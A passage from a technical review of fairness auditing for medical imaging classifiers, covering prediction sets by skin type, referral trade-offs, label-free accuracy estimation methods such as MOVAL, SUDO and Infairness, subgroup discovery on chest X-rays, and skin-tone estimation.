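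Set size also adds little information beyond simpler scores such as predictive entropy. Its rank correlation with entropy was 0.81 for the standard method and 0.77 when each skin type had its own cutoff.

Without using skin-type labels, Kaur and colleagues tried to improve set coverage on the same dataset. Their method adjusts the cutoff for each image using the model's confidence and a "trust score". This score compares the image's distance from training images of the predicted condition with its distance from those of other conditions. If the image is closer to those of another condition, a confident prediction is suspect, and the set should usually be larger.

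With one cutoff for everyone, the prediction sets included the correct condition for 86% of images from the worst-covered skin type. The paper's method raised this to 87%, but the standard error was 1 point, so the improvement may not be real. The method also increased the average set from 27.3 conditions to 30.2, and even the shorter list would help few doctors. Separate cutoffs by skin type left the worst group at 86%, possibly because the smallest groups had few calibration images.

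Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose prediction sets as a measure of fairness, but their skin-lesion results do not establish whether the sets contained the right diagnosis at the guaranteed rate of 80% in each group. They instead report how often the right diagnosis was among the model's two most probable answers. For ISIC 2019, this was between 80% and 100% for each diagnosis at all ages, in both men and women. For the Korean collection, it was roughly 70% to 90%, with no breakdown by age or sex because the dataset doesn't record them.

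Disease may matter more than demographics here. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, results on ISIC images varied more by lesion type and body part than by demographic group.

### What happens to the patients a doctor sees

Accuracy on the remaining cases leaves out the referred patients, who also get a diagnosis. If a hospital refers a share $r$ of a group, and on those patients the doctor is right with probability $d$ and the model with probability $m$, the group's overall accuracy changes by

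$$r\,(d - m)$$

In the example of 1,000 patients, $r$ is 0.2 for both groups, and the model is right about 60% of the referred patients in each. If doctors are right about 90% of them, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 96% in group A and from 70% to 76% in group B. The gap between the groups stays at 20 points overall, but it widens to 25 points among the patients the model still classifies.

The gap then depends on how accurate the doctors are and how many patients the hospital refers. If doctors diagnosed only 60% of the referred patients in group B correctly, that group would gain nothing and the gap would be 26 points. This is a realistic concern for skin cancer, because the dermatologists who assessed the DDI photographs detected a smaller share of cancers on dark skin than on light skin. If doctors were instead correct 90% of the time in both groups, and the hospital referred 40 patients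 from group B rather than 20, that group would reach 82% and the gap would shrink to 14 points. This assumes the model alone would still have diagnosed 60% of those 40 patients correctly.

Images that are hard for a model can also be hard for doctors. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tested dermatologists on skin images that several neural networks had misclassified, along with a control group of images. The dermatologists did much worse on the misclassified images and recognised none of the basal cell carcinomas (a common skin cancer) among them. However, the images were chosen because the networks got them wrong, not because uncertainty was high. Some of the recorded diagnoses could also be wrong. For example, dermatologists mostly chose actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch, for some images labelled as melanoma.

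*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested the opposite of referral, replacing the radiologist's opinion with the model's in uncertain cases. AUROC rose from 0.830 for radiologists alone to 0.843, while the model alone reached 0.859. If a model is at least as good as the doctors on uncertain cases, withholding its answer may harm those patients. The AUROC figures are averages over all readers and patients, so they can't show whether one racial group would be harmed more than another.

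### The cost of more frequent referral

If a group needs more referrals to get equal accuracy, more of its patients wait for a second opinion. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this trade-off under UK law, using consumer credit and criminal reoffending as examples. It compares withholding uncertain predictions from the human decision-maker with showing them with a yellow warning flag.

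Withholding uncertain predictions creates two tracks. People with confident predictions get a fast, consistent decision with the software's help, while the rest wait longer and depend more on which official handles their case. If under-represented groups have more uncertain predictions, they end up on the slower track more often. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding and flagging both risk unlawful discrimination, but that flagging is easier to defend under the Equality Act 2010 because everyone still gets the prediction. They are unsure whether flagging would improve decisions, since people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong.

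*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also warns that referral based on confidence falls disproportionately on small groups. It instead proposes drawing on evidence from the broader groups that contain a small group, and withholding a prediction only when the data contradict every possible answer.

Medical referral differs from referral in credit decisions because it can bring in new information. A doctor can examine the patient or order a biopsy, while a loan officer has no way of knowing whether an applicant will default. However, medical referral can also lead to unnecessary biopsies.

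Two of the four clinicians Lu and colleagues interviewed suggested that, depending on the clinical situation, software should not show low-confidence predictions. If a model were uncertain mainly about dark skin, hiding those predictions would mean that doctors got its help mostly with light-skinned patients.

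## Can accuracy by group be estimated without diagnoses?

An auditor who knows each patient's race or skin tone but has no diagnoses can estimate accuracy for each group, provided that something measured on older, labelled images still holds in every group. Checking this assumption requires diagnoses for at least some of those patients. With a few hundred diagnoses from randomly chosen patients, the auditor can drop the assumption and still use the thousands of images without diagnoses.

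### Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence over a set of images equals its expected accuracy on them. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ images and confidences $c_i$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} c_i$$

Four predictions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 give an estimated accuracy of 80%, although nobody knows which of them are right.

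Neural networks are often overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) measured the error in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They trained a classifier for seven skin diagnoses on 70% of HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 lesion images, and kept the rest as validation images, using their diagnoses for calibration. On seven collections from other institutions, the estimate of the classifier's accuracy was off by an average of 20.8 percentage points.

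Several corrections use the validation images to improve the estimate. One is temperature scaling, with the temperature set so that average confidence equals accuracy on those images. A simpler method measures the model's overconfidence on the validation images and subtracts it from the average confidence on the new ones. A third method counts the images above a confidence threshold instead of averaging. If the model is right on 80% of the validation images, the method sets the threshold so that 80% of those images exceed it. If 65% of the new images exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

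Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each diagnosis the model can predict. This matters when the mix of predictions changes. Suppose 80% of predictions on the validation images are "benign", with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 20% are "malignant", with a mean confidence of 0.80. Accuracy is 0.85 for both, so the model is overconfident by 0.07 overall. At a new hospital, half the predictions are "malignant" and the mean confidence for each diagnosis is unchanged, so the overall mean is 0.875. Subtracting 0.07 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.805. Correcting each diagnosis separately gives 0.85, which is right if the accuracy for each diagnosis has not changed.

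On the skin-lesion collections, separate corrections helped some methods and not others:

| Correction | Average error, one correction for all diagnoses | Average error, one per predicted diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 11.0 points | 11.1 points |
| Subtracting overconfidence | 15.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Counting images above a level | 8.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Temperature scaling, then counting | 6.9 points | 4.7 points |

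MOVAL's final estimate averages three methods and had an error of 3.9 points. The errors varied a lot between collections, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Li and colleagues chose different combinations of methods for different tasks and performance measures. If they had seen the test results when they chose, the 3.9-point figure understates MOVAL's error.

### What has to hold in every group

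The classes in MOVAL are diagnoses, not groups of patients, and Li and colleagues did not test it by race or skin tone. An error of 3.9 points for a whole collection is a poor guide to how well MOVAL would estimate the accuracy gap between two groups within it, because the errors in the two groups' estimates cancel out if they are in the same direction but add up if they are in opposite directions.

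Some of these corrections can't improve the estimated accuracy gap between groups. Subtracting 0.07 from both groups' average confidence, for example, leaves the estimated gap equal to the difference in raw confidence. Using a separate correction for each predicted diagnosis changes the estimated gap only if the model predicts the diagnoses in different proportions for the two groups.

For the estimate to be right in a group, a given confidence in a given answer has to mean the same thing there as it did in the validation images. For confidence $c$, predicted diagnosis $k$ and group $g$,

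$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{correct} \mid c, k, g) = P_{\text{validation}}(\text{correct} \mid c, k)$$

This is a strong assumption for a group that barely appears in the validation images. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner or site, and they advise users to make sure new patients come from similar regions and demographics. They also acknowledge that no one can determine a model's performance from unlabelled images without some assumption of this kind. When the assumption is in doubt, they recommend checking the estimate on a small labelled sample.

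Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, proved a limit on the damage. If the calibration curve used for group A is wrong by $e_A$ on average, and the one for group B by $e_B$, then

$$\left|\text{estimated gap} - \text{true gap}\right| \le e_A + e_B$$

The earlier example had equal confidence and a hidden 15-point gap. If the overconfidence in that example is the same at every confidence level, $e_A$ is 0 and $e_B$ is 0.15, so the error is as large as the limit allows. The limit is useful for planning but not as a check, because an auditor needs diagnoses from each group to know $e_A$ and $e_B$.

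### SUDO: trying out both answers

Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, proposed a method that doesn't take the model's confidence at face value. They call it SUDO, for pseudo-label discrepancy. It has five steps:

1. The software runs the model on the unlabelled images and records the probability of disease for each.
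2. It sorts the images into intervals of probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.
3. It draws a sample from one interval and gives every image in it the same temporary label, for example "benign". It adds an equal number of images with confirmed malignant diagnoses from the original training data.
4. It trains a second, simple classifier to tell the two sets apart.
5. It tests this second classifier on other images with confirmed diagnoses. Then it repeats steps 3 to 5 with the opposite temporary label, "malignant", and confirmed benign images.

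SUDO is the difference in performance between the two versions of the second classifier. Suppose every image in the sample is benign. With the label "benign", the classifier learns to separate benign lesions from malignant ones and might reach an AUROC of 0.85. With the label "malignant", it has to separate benign lesions from other benign lesions and might stay near 0.50. The difference of 0.35 suggests nearly all the images are of one kind. If half the images are malignant, each temporary label is wrong for half of them, and the difference should be close to 0.

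Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on DDI, the Stanford skin images with biopsy results, using the DeepDerm and HAM10000 classifiers. They divided each model's predictions into ten intervals and compared SUDO with the true share of malignant lesions in each. The strength of the correlation was 0.76 for HAM10000. For DeepDerm, the article's text gives 0.84 and a figure caption gives 0.94. With only ten points, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.96, so either figure is compatible with a fairly loose relationship. On tissue slides from a hospital whose slides were not in the training data, the strength of the correlation was 0.79.

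They tested for bias on images that the HAM10000 model would classify as benign, meaning those it gave a malignancy probability below 0.20. They sampled 200 images for each skin-tone group.

| | FST 1–2 | FST 5–6 |
|---|---|---|
| SUDO (no diagnoses used) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Share of "benign" calls that were right | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Both measures favour light skin, but a difference of 0.02 can't support Kiyasseh and colleagues' conclusion that SUDO identified the bias. The article gives no confidence interval for either value, although the team repeated SUDO experiments five times with different samples and could have reported the spread. Their results suggest that the spread could be large. In a test on doctors' notes, SUDO for one interval changed from 0.05 to −0.05 when they sampled 200 notes instead of 50, a change five times as large as the difference between the skin tones.

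The comparison with the biopsy results is also weak. With about 200 images per group, the gap of 0.05 in the share of correct "benign" calls has a standard error of about 0.04, so it could be due to chance. Even if SUDO carried no information about skin tone, it would get the direction of the gap right half the time.

DDI has 159 benign lesions on light skin, so if 83% of the model's "benign" calls in that group were right, it made fewer than 195 of them. Kiyasseh and colleagues report sampling 200. Unless the two figures use different cut-offs, some images must have been sampled more than once. Repeated runs would then reuse nearly the same patients, and the spread of their results would understate the real uncertainty.

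It is also unclear what 0.60 and 0.58 measure. According to the article's methods section, the team calculated the AUROC of the second classifiers, so the values might be AUROCs rather than differences between two AUROCs.

The team could test whether chance could explain the 0.02 difference by shuffling the skin-tone labels among the images, recalculating SUDO for the two shuffled groups, and repeating this a thousand times. If the shuffled groups often differed by 0.02 or more, the original difference would not be evidence of bias. This test needs no diagnoses, and it would take little computation because the second classifier is a logistic regression on stored image features. Kiyasseh and colleagues describe SUDO as a first step and say that significance tests should follow.

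Even with a larger sample, SUDO might reflect skin colour rather than disease. In step 4, the second classifier compares new images with images from the original training data. If dark skin is rare in that data, the classifier can separate the two sets by skin colour and learn little about disease. SUDO would then be lower for dark skin even if the model's calls were equally good for both groups. SUDO can also differ between groups because cancer is more common in one of them, since that group will usually have more cancers among its "benign" calls. DDI avoids this problem because its two groups have almost the same share of cancers.

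SUDO's main advantage is that it can work with an overconfident model. On product reviews, its results still correlated well with the true labels after Kiyasseh and colleagues deliberately overtrained the model to make its probabilities more extreme. But SUDO needs correct labels in step 5. In a simulation, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33 when they flipped half the labels at random. That is a very harsh test, because flipping half the labels leaves no information in them when there are only two possible answers. It doesn't show how well SUDO would work with a more realistic error rate, such as 10% of diagnoses being wrong.

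### Testing an outline on other patients

Reverse classification accuracy is an older method with a similar logic, and works for software that outlines organs. Gaggion and colleagues used it to estimate differences between men and women on chest X-rays. To check a predicted outline of a patient's lungs, their software finds the most similar X-rays in a reference collection with expert outlines. It stretches the patient's X-ray until it lines up with each reference X-ray, and the predicted outline stretches with it. It then compares the result with the expert's outline using the Dice score:

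$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two outlined areas. Dice is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The average over the reference X-rays is the estimated quality of the original outline. The idea is that a good outline of one patient's lungs should still fit after the software has stretched it onto someone else's, whereas a bad one should not.

To test whether this detects a gap between the sexes, Gaggion and colleagues saved 12 versions of a network at different stages of training. They applied one version to the men and one to the women, which gave 144 pairings with known gaps in quality. The estimated gap had the right sign in 90% of pairings for lungs and 92% for hearts. When they left out true gaps smaller than 0.02, these figures rose to 100% and 96%.

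These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 144 pairings reuse the same 12 results for men and 12 for women, so they are far from independent. Some pairings combine a network that had barely started training with a finished one, and few real models would have such a large gap between men and women.

In a more realistic test, the team trained networks on men only or on women only. Both did better on women, and the estimated gaps correlated strongly with the true ones. But the estimates were not on the same scale as the true gaps, and the scale differed between lungs and hearts. An auditor can therefore use the method to judge which sex gets worse outlines, but needs some expert outlines from the new hospital to estimate how much worse they are.

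*ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to give a range for each outline's quality instead of a single estimate. The range comes from conformal prediction, so its guarantee can fail in a small group, as it can for sets of diagnoses.

Reverse classification accuracy can't check a single diagnosis. Software can transfer an outline of one patient's lungs to another's because everyone's lungs have roughly the same shape and position, but a melanoma diagnosis in one patient doesn't indicate whether the next patient has it. SUDO instead tests a whole batch of temporary diagnoses at once, so it can't determine whether any individual prediction is reliable.

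### Adding a few hundred diagnoses

An auditor using diagnoses alone needs a great many of them to estimate a gap between groups precisely. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the smaller group makes up 20% of patients, 20% of each group has the disease, and sensitivity is 95% in one group and 90% in the other. To have a 95% chance of estimating the gap to within 1 percentage point, an auditor would need at least 96,000 diagnoses. A margin of 5 points would take about 3,800, since the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

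Unlabelled images can reduce the number of diagnoses needed. Suppose an auditor has diagnoses for 100 patients in one group. The model classified 20 of them as positive, and 12 of those had the disease. It classified the other 80 as negative, and 4 of those had the disease. From these patients alone, sensitivity is 12 out of 16, or 75%. But the model classifies 24% of 10,000 other patients in the group as positive, so the sample contained too few positives. If 60% of patients classified as positive and 5% of those classified as negative have the disease, as in the sample, then the 10,000 include about 1,440 sick patients whom the model detected and 380 whom it missed, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 79%.

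Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, developed this idea into a method called Infairness. For each group, they use the labelled patients to fit a curve that predicts the probability of disease from the model's score, its positive or negative call and, optionally, other information such as age. They apply the curve to every unlabelled patient. If $\hat m_i$ is patient $i$'s predicted probability and $D_i$ is 1 for a positive call and 0 for a negative one, the estimated sensitivity is

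$$\widehat{\text{sensitivity}}_g = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} D_i\,\hat m_i}{\sum_{i \in g} \hat m_i}$$

With enough labelled patients, the sensitivity estimate approaches the true value even if the curve has the wrong shape and is wrong for individual patients. Because the curve includes the model's call, fitting it makes the predicted number of sick patients match the actual number in the labelled sample, separately for positive and negative calls. Sensitivity depends only on these totals.

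Ji and colleagues' earlier method also fits a separate curve for each group, but relies on the curve having the right shape. Gao and Gronsbell tested a simplified version of it in simulations. It was the most precise method when the curve had the right shape. When the shape was wrong, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 diagnoses, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the extra diagnoses narrowed the intervals around a wrong value.

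Gao and Gronsbell also audited a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, comparing men with women. They had 500 X-rays labelled by radiologists and 64,740 without labels, one per patient. For the gap in sensitivity, Infairness was 2.56 times as efficient as using the labelled X-rays alone, equivalent to having 1,280 labels instead of 500. For the gap in false positive rate, it was 1.97 times as efficient. (The article gives this as 56.3% less variance, but it works out at 49%.) Confidence intervals shrink more slowly than variance, so the intervals for the two gaps were about 38% and 29% narrower.

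The audit found no clear difference in false positive rate between the sexes but a possible difference in sensitivity. It could not cover race because the team's version of the data did not include it. A second audit compared White and non-White patients, using a model that identifies depression from hospital records. With 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients, Infairness cut the variance by at least 43.5% and found no significant difference between the two groups.

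Another method for combining labelled and unlabelled data had even larger gains on hospital records. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reports that the method's errors in estimating performance by subgroup were 5.3 times smaller for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age than with labelled data alone. However, the method appears to apply one estimated relationship between scores and outcomes to every group, which could hide part of the gap between groups if a model were overconfident about only one of them.

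### Where the diagnoses come from

Infairness depends on the labelled patients being a random sample. A dermatology clinic's existing biopsy results are not a random sample, because they leave out most harmless-looking lesions, including cancers that a biased model may also miss. Biopsying such lesions at random would be hard to justify. The method suits radiology better, since radiologists can label a random set of X-rays without doing anything further to the patients.

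Using another model to supply the labels is cheaper but can distort the audit. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied software that outlines the neck bones on MRI scans. Experts drew some of the outlines in their dataset, and a model trained on those drew many more. A new model trained on the same expert outlines agreed more closely with the machine-made outlines than with the experts'. Scoring the same predictions against the machine-made outlines raised the Dice score by about 8 points and made a non-significant difference between age groups significant. Infairness also uses a model to fill in missing diagnoses, but its random sample of expert labels keeps the totals accurate.

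The methods differ mainly in the labels they need. All of them also require the model's outputs and a record of each patient's group.

| Method | Labels needed | Result | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | None | Accuracy in each group | The model is more overconfident about one group |
| MOVAL | Diagnoses for images from the original source | Accuracy, sensitivity, AUROC and other measures | A given confidence means something different in one group |
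| SUDO | Diagnoses for images from the original source | A relative score for a range of predictions | The difference is within sampling noise, or skin colour or cameras dominate the comparison |
| Reverse classification accuracy | Expert outlines for reference images | Which group gets worse outlines | The gap is small, its size matters, or the task is diagnosis |
| Ji and colleagues' method | Some diagnoses from every group | Performance gap with an interval | The calibration curve has the wrong shape |
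| Infairness | Diagnoses for a random sample of every group | Performance gap with an interval | The sample is not random, or includes too few sick patients from one group |

Small groups remain a problem even for Infairness. If a group makes up 5% of patients and 10% of them have the disease, a random sample of 500 patients will include only two or three sick patients from that group. Gao and Gronsbell note that an auditor can instead decide in advance how many patients to sample at random from each group. Sampling 250 from each of two groups would give about 25 sick patients in each. If sensitivity is around 70%, the margin of error for the gap is about 25 points using the diagnoses alone, or 16 if unlabelled images help as much as they did in the chest X-ray audit. Either margin is small enough to detect a gap like DeepDerm's on DDI, where sensitivity was 46 points lower on dark skin,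 but a gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

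## How can a deployed model be checked when nobody recorded the groups?

Without knowing anything about its patients, a hospital can find sets of similar images on which a model does badly. To learn whether the model does worse for one race or skin tone, it has to find out both the diagnosis and the race or skin tone of at least a sample of patients. A full check has five steps:

| Step | Diagnoses needed? | Race or skin tone needed? |
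|---|---|---|
| 1. Record uncertainty on a labelled baseline | Yes, for older images | No |
| 2. Watch the scores for change | No | No |
| 3. Group similar cases and see where uncertainty is high | No | No |
| 4. Obtain diagnoses for a sample | Yes | No |
| 5. Test the suspected gap | Yes | Yes, if the gap is between races or skin tones |

Researchers have tested parts of this separately, but apparently not the whole sequence on a deployed model.

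### Recording a baseline and watching for change

For the baseline, the hospital runs the model on images with confirmed diagnoses. For each image, it stores the uncertainty score, the model's answer, whether the answer was right, and any other information in the file, such as the type of scanner. The hospital needs the diagnoses to check that uncertainty scores are higher on wrong answers, because otherwise they aren't useful for monitoring. The manufacturer's figures rarely cover race. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 4% of AI devices approved in the US came with information on race or ethnicity.

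The hospital then tracks the average uncertainty score. Suppose the baseline average was 0.14, individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.12, and the model reads 400 images a week. The weekly average has a standard error of 0.12/√400 = 0.006, and a common rule is to investigate any change of more than three standard errors, which is 0.018 here. If uncertainty doubles from 0.14 to 0.28 in a group that makes up 5% of patients, the weekly average rises by only 0.007, which is too little to trigger an investigation.

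If the hospital could look at that group's 20 weekly images separately, it would have seen their average move by 0.14, about five times its standard error of 0.027. This is a good reason to sort the images into groups early and watch each group. Doing so would cause a few more false alarms, about two a year by chance if the hospital applied the same rule to 15 groups every week.

Watching for change can't reveal a gap that was there from the start. If a model has always missed more cancers on dark skin, its scores on dark skin are already part of the baseline, so there is no change to detect. A hospital should carry out the other steps once at the outset, without waiting for an alarm.

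### Sorting images without recorded groups

Subgroup discovery means finding sets of similar cases with unusual performance by algorithm. Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version of a method called DOMINO:

1. A general-purpose image network, separate from the classifier, turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The team mainly used CLIP, which was trained on ordinary pictures and their captions.
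2. A standard technique, principal component analysis, shortens the list while keeping the main differences between images.
3. The software adds the classifier's predicted probabilities.
4. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the images as coming from a fixed number of bell-shaped clouds. The team always used 15.
5. It assigns each new image to the cloud that fits it best.
6. The auditor compares accuracy between the groups.

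If $S_j$ is group $j$, $z_i$ the shortened description of image $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction, step 4 looks for the groups that make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the prediction counts compared with the image's appearance. Suppose two groups are equally common and an image looks twice as typical of the first. The classifier labels it positive, as it does for 60% of images in the first group and 80% in the second. With $\gamma = 1$, the first group fits better (2 × 0.6 = 1.2, against 0.8). With $\gamma = 10$, the second group fits about nine times as well, so the image is assigned to that group despite its appearance.

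The original DOMINO also used diagnoses for clustering. Bissoto and colleagues removed them so that the method would work on new, unlabelled patients, and needed diagnoses only to measure accuracy in step 6. But the method also requires someone to choose $\gamma$. An earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), set it to 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions after checking how well the groups matched recorded attributes. A hospital with no such records would have to use a value chosen elsewhere.

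Neither study used a separate uncertainty score, but the predicted probabilities in step 3 reflect the model's confidence, so confidence influenced the groups indirectly. A hospital could add an uncertainty score by averaging it within each group after step 5 and checking the groups with the highest averages first. Clustering only the uncertain images would take less work, but it would leave out every mistake the model made with confidence.

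### What the groups looked like on chest X-rays

In the 2026 study, Bissoto and colleagues trained a network to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, a collection of 223,228 images with unusually detailed records. They used one tenth of the images to find the groups and another tenth, 22,281 images, to measure performance. For comparison, they measured performance in 17 recorded groups, defined by features such as sex, age, race, body weight and the angle of the X-ray.

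| | Discovered groups | Recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Share of images with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |

(The abstract gives 0.90 as the top accuracy for discovered groups, but the detailed results include a group at 0.92.)

The team concludes that discovery reveals gaps that recorded groups miss. That is probably true in some cases, but the accuracy range is weak evidence for it. In the worst group, A5, sensitivity and the false positive rate were both 0.98, so the model called nearly every image positive. A5 is therefore mostly a collection of positive calls, and its accuracy of 0.61 is roughly the share of those calls that were right.

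Any classifier like this one would produce such a group. On the whole test set, sensitivity was 0.47, the false positive rate 0.06 and accuracy 0.87, which implies that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart. Splitting the images by the model's answer alone would therefore have given accuracies of about 0.58 for positive calls and 0.91 for negative calls, which covers nearly the whole range of accuracies in the 15 discovered groups.

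Bissoto and colleagues point out that sensitivity also varied, and that it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. But it does depend on how the groups were formed. Sensitivity is near 1 by construction in a group made up of positive calls, and near 0 in one made up of negative calls. AUROC is harder to distort this way, though a group chosen for its high scores has only a narrow range of scores to rank by. A5 was the only group of either kind with a significant difference in AUROC.

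The earlier study's most striking result has the same problem. Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 738 skin lesion images, 17 of them malignant, on which the model was right only 5% of the time. It must therefore have called at least 680 of the 721 harmless lesions malignant. A clinic would want to know about these false alarms, but it would also find them by reviewing the lesions the model called malignant.

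Uncertainty scores can also miss a group on which the model is overconfident, such as A5. The paper describes the model's confidence in this group as "systematically inflated", so an uncertainty score computed from that confidence could well have been low for the group with the most errors. The paper doesn't report A5's mean confidence, which would show whether it was.

### Did discovery find the racial gap?

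The classifier's sensitivity was 0.60 for patients recorded as Black, compared with 0.47 overall, and its false positive rate was 0.11, compared with 0.06. Bissoto and colleagues call this the largest disparity among the recorded groups. When they checked which recorded attributes were unusually common in each discovered group, the only racial or ethnic category that stood out was "Pacific Islander", in one group. An auditor with the 15 discovered groups but no record of race would not have learned that the model performed differently for Black patients.

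The discovered groups mostly followed how the X-ray was taken: whether it was from the front or the side, whether the beam passed from front to back or back to front, and whether tubes and wires were in view. In the earlier study, groups of skin lesions followed the lesion's area and colour. Neither the X-ray groups nor the skin-lesion groups matched the patients' sex. The result also depends on the network in step 1. With BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and text, the software found a group of older patients in which sensitivity was 0.17, but with ordinary CLIP it did not. A racial gap may therefore exist even if the software finds no racial group.

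Group discovery works better when the cause of the errors is visible in the image. Bissoto and colleagues added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to some X-rays so that both were more common on diseased images. A classifier trained on these images learned to rely on the lines and tags, and the discovered groups separated all four combinations of the two. An audit that grouped images only by the lines underestimated the gaps between groups.

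On the unaltered X-rays, the team noticed many pacemakers in the second-worst group, A10. They retrained the model to do better on A10, without giving it pacemaker labels, and balanced accuracy on images labeled as having pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With only 200 such images, the improvement could be due to chance, but A10 still gave the team a useful lead without anyone having to suspect pacemakers beforehand.

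### Searching for faults that researchers planted

When researchers plant a fault, they know which group the software should find. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* ("slice" means a discovered group), Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained small chest X-ray classifiers with one of three planted faults and repeated each experiment 100 times. They measured how many of the ten images most typical of a group had the planted feature. The last column gives the share of all misclassified images with that feature, without any grouping.

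| Planted fault | Groups from images | Groups from images and scan records | No grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model links medical devices to the absence of a collapsed lung | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Few side views of enlarged hearts in training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 30% of diseased frontal images labelled healthy | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Grouping helped most when side views were scarce and hardly helped when labels were wrong. The second result is discouraging because biased records are one of the likelier causes of a racial gap where the model is confident. The values are also somewhat optimistic, because in each run the team reported whichever of up to five groups best matched the planted fault, and an auditor who doesn't know the fault can't make that choice.

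Unlike Bissoto and colleagues' clustering, Liu and colleagues' used a diagnosis for every image, so a hospital could run it on the labelled baseline but not on new patients. It also did not use an uncertainty score. Its most practical feature is that it helps explain what the images in a group share. The software compares radiologists' reports for the misclassified images in a group with reports for correctly classified images of the same class, and lists the words that are more common in the first set. These included "tube" and "line" for the device fault, and "lateral" for the side views. Hospitals already have these reports, so they could name a group with little extra work.

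### Estimating skin tone from the picture

If the suspected gap concerns skin tone, software can estimate skin tone from the picture. The usual measure is the individual typology angle, which is higher for lighter skin. Kim and colleagues computed it from the average colour of the healthy skin. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) instead calculate an angle for every pixel of healthy skin and keep the full distribution of angles, because sorting patients into types can hide people whose skin is unusual for their type. King notes that skin tone, unlike Fitzpatrick type, can change after time in the sun.

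*Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* tests how well such angles match real skin colour, using dermatoscope images of 64 people whose skin colour was also measured with a colorimeter. On a scale where 100% is perfect agreement, angles from two common pixel-based methods scored only 44% and 58% against the colorimeter readings. Repeated colorimeter readings around the same lesion scored 98% against each other.

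The paper's own method reached 94%. Instead of averaging pixels, the researchers trained a network to predict the colorimeter's reading. They first trained it to recognise Fitzpatrick types on several public collections and on computer-generated skin. They then trained it to output lightness $L$, a red-green value $a$ and a yellow-blue value $b$, penalising the distance between the prediction and the measured colour:

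$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\hat L - L)^2 + (\hat a - a)^2 + (\hat b - b)^2}$$

The angle is calculated from the predicted $L$ and $b$. A second network, which predicts Fitzpatrick type, was less reliable. Its agreement with the type an expert assigned in person was 0.53 (weighted kappa), compared with 0.66 for people labelling the images. On average, it rated type 1 skin about 1.2 types too dark and type 6 skin about 0.9 types too light. These errors would affect an audit that compares the lightest skin with the darkest.

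The colour network is a clear improvement, but the evidence comes from only benign lesions at one centre, and the researchers could test the angle only on normal skin. The evidence is also limited to dermatoscope images, and lighting varies more in phone photographs.

Even a good skin-tone estimator can understate a gap in error rates when the group is small. Suppose 5% of patients have dark skin, and the estimator correctly labels 90% of them but also labels 5% of the other patients as dark-skinned. Then only 49% of the images labelled "dark" show dark skin. If the classifier is wrong about 15% of dark-skinned patients and 10% of everyone else, the auditor will measure error rates of 12.4% and 10.0%, a gap less than half the true size. This assumes that the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, but poor lighting could cause both.

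The estimate is therefore more useful for choosing which patients to examine than for drawing the final conclusion. In this example, about half the patients labelled "dark" have dark skin, compared with one in 20 in the whole clinic. A doctor who examines the selected patients can record their skin type at the same visit. A smaller sample of patients labelled "light" is still necessary, because the software misses a tenth of the dark-skinned patients and the classifier may perform differently on them.

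### Should a hospital infer race?

For X-rays and mammograms, the equivalent would be software that predicts race. Networks can do this far better than radiologists. They stayed accurate even after researchers altered features such as body build and tissue density, according to Stanford HAI's *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System* (2021).

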